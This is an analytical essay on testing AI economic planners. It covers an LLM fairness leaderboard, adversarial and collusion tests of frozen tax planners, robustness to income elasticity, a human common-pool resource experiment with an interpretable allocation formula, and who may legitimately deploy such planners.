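Taking turns does well for a rule that needs no training, and a planner that can't beat such rules isn't worth using. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares 20 language models with simple rules of this kind. Each model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to 12 residents, who are smaller language models of differing ability. A resident earns a commission for every task it receives, even if it fails. The mayor can then give the failed task to someone else. There are 63 series of 50 tasks, all maths problems or factual questions. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same residents tend to do best throughout a series, which means that sharing tasks more evenly tends to lower overall performance.

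The score is (1 − Gini) × return on investment. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor spread the tasks, and the return is the number of correct answers divided by the computing time they took.

| Who assigns the tasks | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.13 |
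| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.63 |
| Grok-4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 (high), the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 17.97 |
| Rule: one of the six highest returns | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.01 |

Two one-line rules beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. But the last rule in the table, also a simple one, did worse than every model.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, putting total output ahead of equality. The table supports only part of this. The models did spread tasks unequally, but the highest return any of them achieved was 69, little more than half that of the rule based on returns. An allocator that really pursued output would have done better. Many of the models seem to have misjudged who was good at the work. The prompt listed each resident's scores on standard tests, and Grok-4 assigned tasks largely by those scores (a correlation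 of 0.88) rather than by the returns residents actually produced (0.26). For Claude Sonnet 4, which ranked fifth, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.77.

The benchmark's premise is also questionable. It treats receiving a task as welfare, which is true in the story because each task brings a commission and has no downside for the resident. In Gather-Trade-Build, work lowers utility. If the tasks were tiring and the pay were shared, the resident with the most tasks would be the worst off, but the same Gini coefficient would count that resident as the best off. The vanilla prompt also tells the mayor to be fair and efficient without giving the formula. A model that applied a different view of fairness, such as one in which good workers deserve more tasks, would score badly for doing so. This does not excuse Grok-4's score, because the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks did better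 on both equality and returns.

All 20 models date from 2025, and the version published in July 2026, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2026), still covers 20. Other work from 2026 suggests a better test. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to raise total welfare instead of equalising benefits. Models followed a particular criterion best when it was stated as a mathematical objective without the word "fairness", which led them to mix in their own ideas. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, infer a welfare function from a model's choices. They assume that the function is a power mean, the family that Pardeshi and colleagues used for human policymakers, and ask the model to compare pairs of outcomes. The number of questions grows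 only with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. If each answer halves the candidates, ten answers cut a thousand of them down to one. A designer could use this method to find out which welfare function a language model acts on before making it the planner.

The answer may change with the prompt, however. When Shi and colleagues added a threat of penalties for inequality to the prompts of ten models, 1 − Gini rose by an average of 0.08 and the return fell by an average of 6.3. A promised reward for equal treatment had a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4 changed most, rising from 0.48 to 0.70 under the threat while its return dropped from 72 to 53. Appeals to fairness as a social norm or a value in itself had less than half the effect. Some of the change may come from better information, because a threat also reveals what raises the score. Even so, no model under any of these prompts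 reached the simple rule's 36.46.

### New agents against a frozen planner

If a planner takes a prompt, anyone who can add a sentence to that prompt can change who gets what. Planners without prompts also have weak points, which the agents trained alongside them may never have looked for or may have had too little time to find. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that learned mechanisms come with no guarantee against strategic behaviour, and that someone could probably train a participant to disrupt one. They compare this to fooling an image classifier with small, deliberate changes to a picture.

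To check a planner, the designer freezes its policy and trains new agents against it. By training agents that pursue their own utility, the designer can find ordinary tax avoidance, such as shifting income between years in Gather-Trade-Build. The designer can also train one agent to lower everyone's welfare, to see how much damage a single participant can do.

Testing for collusion requires a different reward, because agents that each maximise their own utility may never discover a deal that requires trust. Suppose the tax is 10 per cent on the first 50 coins and 40 per cent above that. Two builders alternate good years, so each year one earns 100 coins and pays 25 in tax, while the other earns nothing. If the builder having the good year overpays the other for wood, so that each has an income of 50, they pay 5 each. Over two years, the pair pay 20 coins instead of 50. But the builder that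 overpays first loses out if the other doesn't return the favour. An agent that learns alone responds only to the high price of the wood and stops buying it. Training the two agents on the sum of their utilities removes this obstacle. If the pair then gain a lot, the designer has found a loophole that people who trust each other, such as relatives or business partners, could use.

A study of auctions provides some evidence that this kind of test can show which of two rules is weaker and whether a remedy helps. In the study, described by Tacchetti and colleagues, learning bidders met repeatedly and colluded more often when the winner paid its own bid than when it paid the second-highest bid. When winners pay their own bids, a bidder needs to beat the others by only one step, which makes it easy for the group to return to low bids after one of them has tried a higher one. Telling bidders the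 lowest bid that would have won made the auction more competitive.

Finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one, because the new agents may have trained too briefly, or the simulation may lack options that real people would use, such as moving abroad or hiding income.

### Agents with different tastes

Testing the planner on new agents with the same utility function can't reveal an error in that function. To check for one, the designer changes the agents' utility function but not the planner. The elasticity of income is the natural place to start because Tacchetti and colleagues report that the optimal tax rate can range from about 20 to about 80 per cent depending on assumptions about it.

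Consider a planner that maximises revenue from a flat tax. If income is proportional to (1 − τ)^e, the best rate is 1/(1 + e), which is 71 per cent at the elasticity of 0.4 in the one-step test economy. The table shows how much revenue each rate loses if the true elasticity differs from the one the planner trained on:

| True elasticity | Rate of 83% (trained on 0.2) | Rate of 71% (trained on 0.4) | Rate of 50% (trained on 1) |
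|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| 1 | 44% | 18% | 0% |

Underestimating the elasticity loses more revenue than overestimating it. A planner trained on an elasticity of 0.2 loses 44 per cent of the revenue when the true value is 1, while one trained on 1 loses 25 per cent when the true value is 0.2. A designer who thinks all three elasticities are possible would do best to avoid the highest rate, even if 0.2 seems the most likely value. Training on a mixture of populations builds this caution into the planner.

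The designer can repeat the same exercise for the labour costs, the curvature η and the discount factor. If the planner outperforms the simple rules across the plausible range of values, the designer doesn't need to know the exact ones. If the ranking changes within that range for one of these quantities, better data on that quantity are more useful than further training. These tests still assume that agents maximise some utility function, which people often don't do.

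### A shared pool and real players

Language models may be poor substitutes for people's judgements, though using them would cost less. Karten and colleagues had a model judge whether workers were satisfied with their taxes. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same questions that 150 people had answered about dividing a pirates' treasure, such as whether a given share was acceptable. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, gave the same answer as its human counterpart 61 per cent of the time. Phi-4, a small older model with 14 billion parameters, did best at 67 per cent. A perfect match was impossible because people also disagree with one another, but GPT-5.6-Terra matched even the most common human answer in only 68 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for Phi-4. The models almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at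 their own expense, though some people did. Training two of the models on the human answers mostly taught them to repeat the majority's view.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test with people. Players in its game can destroy the source of their income. The planner maximises the total that players take home, whereas the earlier planner from some of the same researchers maximised votes.

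Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round the planner offers each player some units from the pool. The player keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent before it rejoins the pool. The pool can never hold more than 200 units, and once it is empty it stays empty. Games last 40 rounds, but the players don't know this. The researchers paid them for a randomly chosen number of rounds so that they had no final round to plan for.

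If the planner hands out a full pool of 200 units and every player keeps 29 per cent, the remaining 143 units grow back to 200. The group can then keep 57 units every round, or nearly 2,300 over the whole game. If all four players keep everything in the first round, they get 200 units in total and the game ends. But a player who keeps more than 29 per cent gains all the extra units, while everyone shares the damage to the pool.

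The researchers compared the planner with three fixed rules, all of the form

offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player i's share of the last round's returns)

where R is the size of the pool. With w = 1, everyone gets an equal offer whatever they returned. With w = 0, offers are proportional to returns. The mixed rule uses w = 0.5.

As in the earlier study, the planner trained on networks that imitated people, this time from 537 recorded games. It has a memory, so it can take account of how each player has behaved so far. The researchers then recruited 160 new groups of four, with 40 groups for each mechanism:

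| Mechanism | Games that lasted 40 rounds | With all four players still active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Equal offers usually led to free riding and an empty pool. Proportional offers kept the pool going but drove players out, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and so could never return anything again. The learned planner produced a total surplus about 150 per cent higher than the proportional rule, which had the highest surplus of the three other rules, and with much less inequality. If we score both by surplus × (1 − Gini), the planner's score is roughly three times as high. On the Gini coefficient alone, the planner would rank below the equal and mixed rules, whose players were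 more equal mainly because they all ended up with little.

The planner favoured players who returned a lot when the pool was low, but spread its offers much more evenly when the pool was nearly full. It also excluded players who kept too much, typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

A small example shows why this raises the total. Suppose three players return 90 per cent of whatever they get and the fourth returns nothing:

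| Pool | Who gets offers | Players keep | Pool in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All four equally | 6.5 | 18.9 |
| 20 | Only the three who return | 2 | 25.2 |
| 200 | All four equally | 65 | 189 |
| 200 | Only the three who return | 20 | 200 (another 52 go to waste) |

With 20 units in the pool, the fourth player's share determines whether the pool grows or shrinks. With 200, the reliable players return more than the pool can hold, so excluding the fourth player mostly wastes units. Including that player lets the group keep 45 more units and leaves the pool only 11 units smaller. The fourth player may also start to return something, as the planner's offers seem to have encouraged people to do.

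Equality therefore rose because sharing had become the most efficient way to raise the total. In games that lasted to the end, a larger surplus went with a lower Gini coefficient under the planner (a correlation of −0.5) but with a higher one under the proportional rule (0.69). But the example suggests that this result depends on the pool's cap. If the pool could grow without limit, no returned unit would be wasted, and the same objective might favour giving almost everything to the most reliable player. A designer who wants equality in other settings would have to include it in the welfare function.

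Players in this experiment had only one game to learn how the planner behaved. The researchers therefore had 80 new groups play three games in a row, half with a retrained planner and half with the proportional rule. They told the groups with the proportional rule that keeping 29 per cent would sustain the pool. Surplus rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, so the planner's advantage grew as people gained experience.

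The imitators predicted the human results closely, including how long games lasted and how many players stayed active. This supports training on imitators, at least for this game and for players from the United Kingdom and the United States, the only countries included. The researchers left out games in which someone dropped out, about 10 per cent of the total. Players with no offers have little reason to stay. If they left more often than others, the results understate the harm of long exclusions, and omitting those games probably favours the proportional rule, which excluded players for good.

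### A rule that players can understand

The network in that study was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues looked for a formula that would do the same job. They kept the formula for the fixed rules but let w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)^k

Of the many values of k tried on the imitators, 22 gave the largest surplus. With a power this high, the rule is close to proportional until the pool is almost full. A player who returned nothing in the last round is offered 50 units if the pool holds 200, but 15 if it holds 190, 4 if it holds 180 and less than a tenth of a unit if it holds 150. Lower powers brought excluded players back while the pool was still small and offered them too little to participate properly.

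In a new experiment with 40 groups for each mechanism, the formula's surplus was statistically indistinguishable from the network's, and its Gini coefficient was lower. The researchers then trained a second network on more data and compared it with the formula in 80 groups each. The second network produced more surplus, but the formula again gave a more equal result. The choice between them therefore depends on the welfare function, as it did between A and C. The formula's performance also shows that the first network's advantage over the fixed rules came mostly from sharing more equally as the pool fills up.

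After the game, the players rated the mechanism they had played under on a five-point scale, rather than voting on the mechanisms. They rated the formula higher than the network for fairness, for being easy to understand and for encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again. The formula also scored higher on all of these than the second network, even though that network had earned its players more.

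The comparison wasn't even-handed, though. Players under the formula read that the manager of the pool would give to everyone when it was full and favour those who returned the most when it was low. Players under the network read a deliberately vague description, which said only that the manager aimed to make them all as much money as possible. The formula's popularity may come partly from the better explanation and partly from its more equal results. A fairer test would add a group that plays under the formula with the vague description. If that group rated the formula no higher than the network, the explanation would account for the formula's popularity. That would still favour the formula, since nobody had an equally clear account of the network to offer.

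Other planners may be just as easy to replace with a readable rule. The AI Economist's planner did equally well without its observations, so a printed table of tax rates might replace it in Gather-Trade-Build. A designer can test a substitute as Koster and colleagues did, first on simulated players and then on people. If the substitute does much worse, the difference shows how much performance the public would give up for a rule it can read.

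### Who may put a planner to use

Passing all these tests does not justify letting a planner govern anyone. Koster and colleagues needed each participant's consent for their experiments, as well as approval from an ethics committee run by Google DeepMind but staffed and chaired by academics from outside the company. Taxpayers can't withdraw from a tax, so their consent has to come through political institutions. In most democracies only the legislature can impose taxes, so a learned tax schedule would need its vote like any other.

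That vote means most when legislators can read what they are approving, as they could with a fixed schedule or a short formula. With a network that sets new rates every year, they would be approving rates that have not been set yet. They could limit the permitted rates, set an expiry date or keep the right to suspend the network, but each safeguard weakens the planner's commitment. If people expect a suspension whenever taxes become unpopular, they will save and invest accordingly, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

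Critics fear an "algocracy", in which machines rather than citizens decide a society's rules. Tacchetti and colleagues offer three replies. First, the research is still mostly proof of concept, and the researchers say that learned policies aren't ready for use, especially in sensitive areas such as wealth redistribution and public health. This reply holds only until the planners improve. Second, the ethical problems arise whenever governments rely on data or algorithms, with or without powerful AI, but that is no reason to add to them. Third, studying such planners in experiments may be the best way to learn what harm they could do, which justifies running the experiments but not deploying the planners.

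A stronger reply, from Koster and colleagues, is that machine learning can inform policymakers without replacing them. In their study, people turned an idea from the network into a formula, and other people tried it out. A government that worked this way would never need to run the network. This reply is weaker if officials adopt whatever the planner proposes because they lack the time or skill to question it. To prevent that, a designer can give them several outcomes to choose from and show each outcome's losses under rival welfare functions.

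Before the legislature votes, the people affected may want more of a say than casting votes or giving ratings allows. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest panels of citizens drawn by lot, and hope that language models can help people with different views reach agreement through discussion. Such a panel could examine the welfare function as well as the tax rates, and have the planner retrained if the panel rejected the function.
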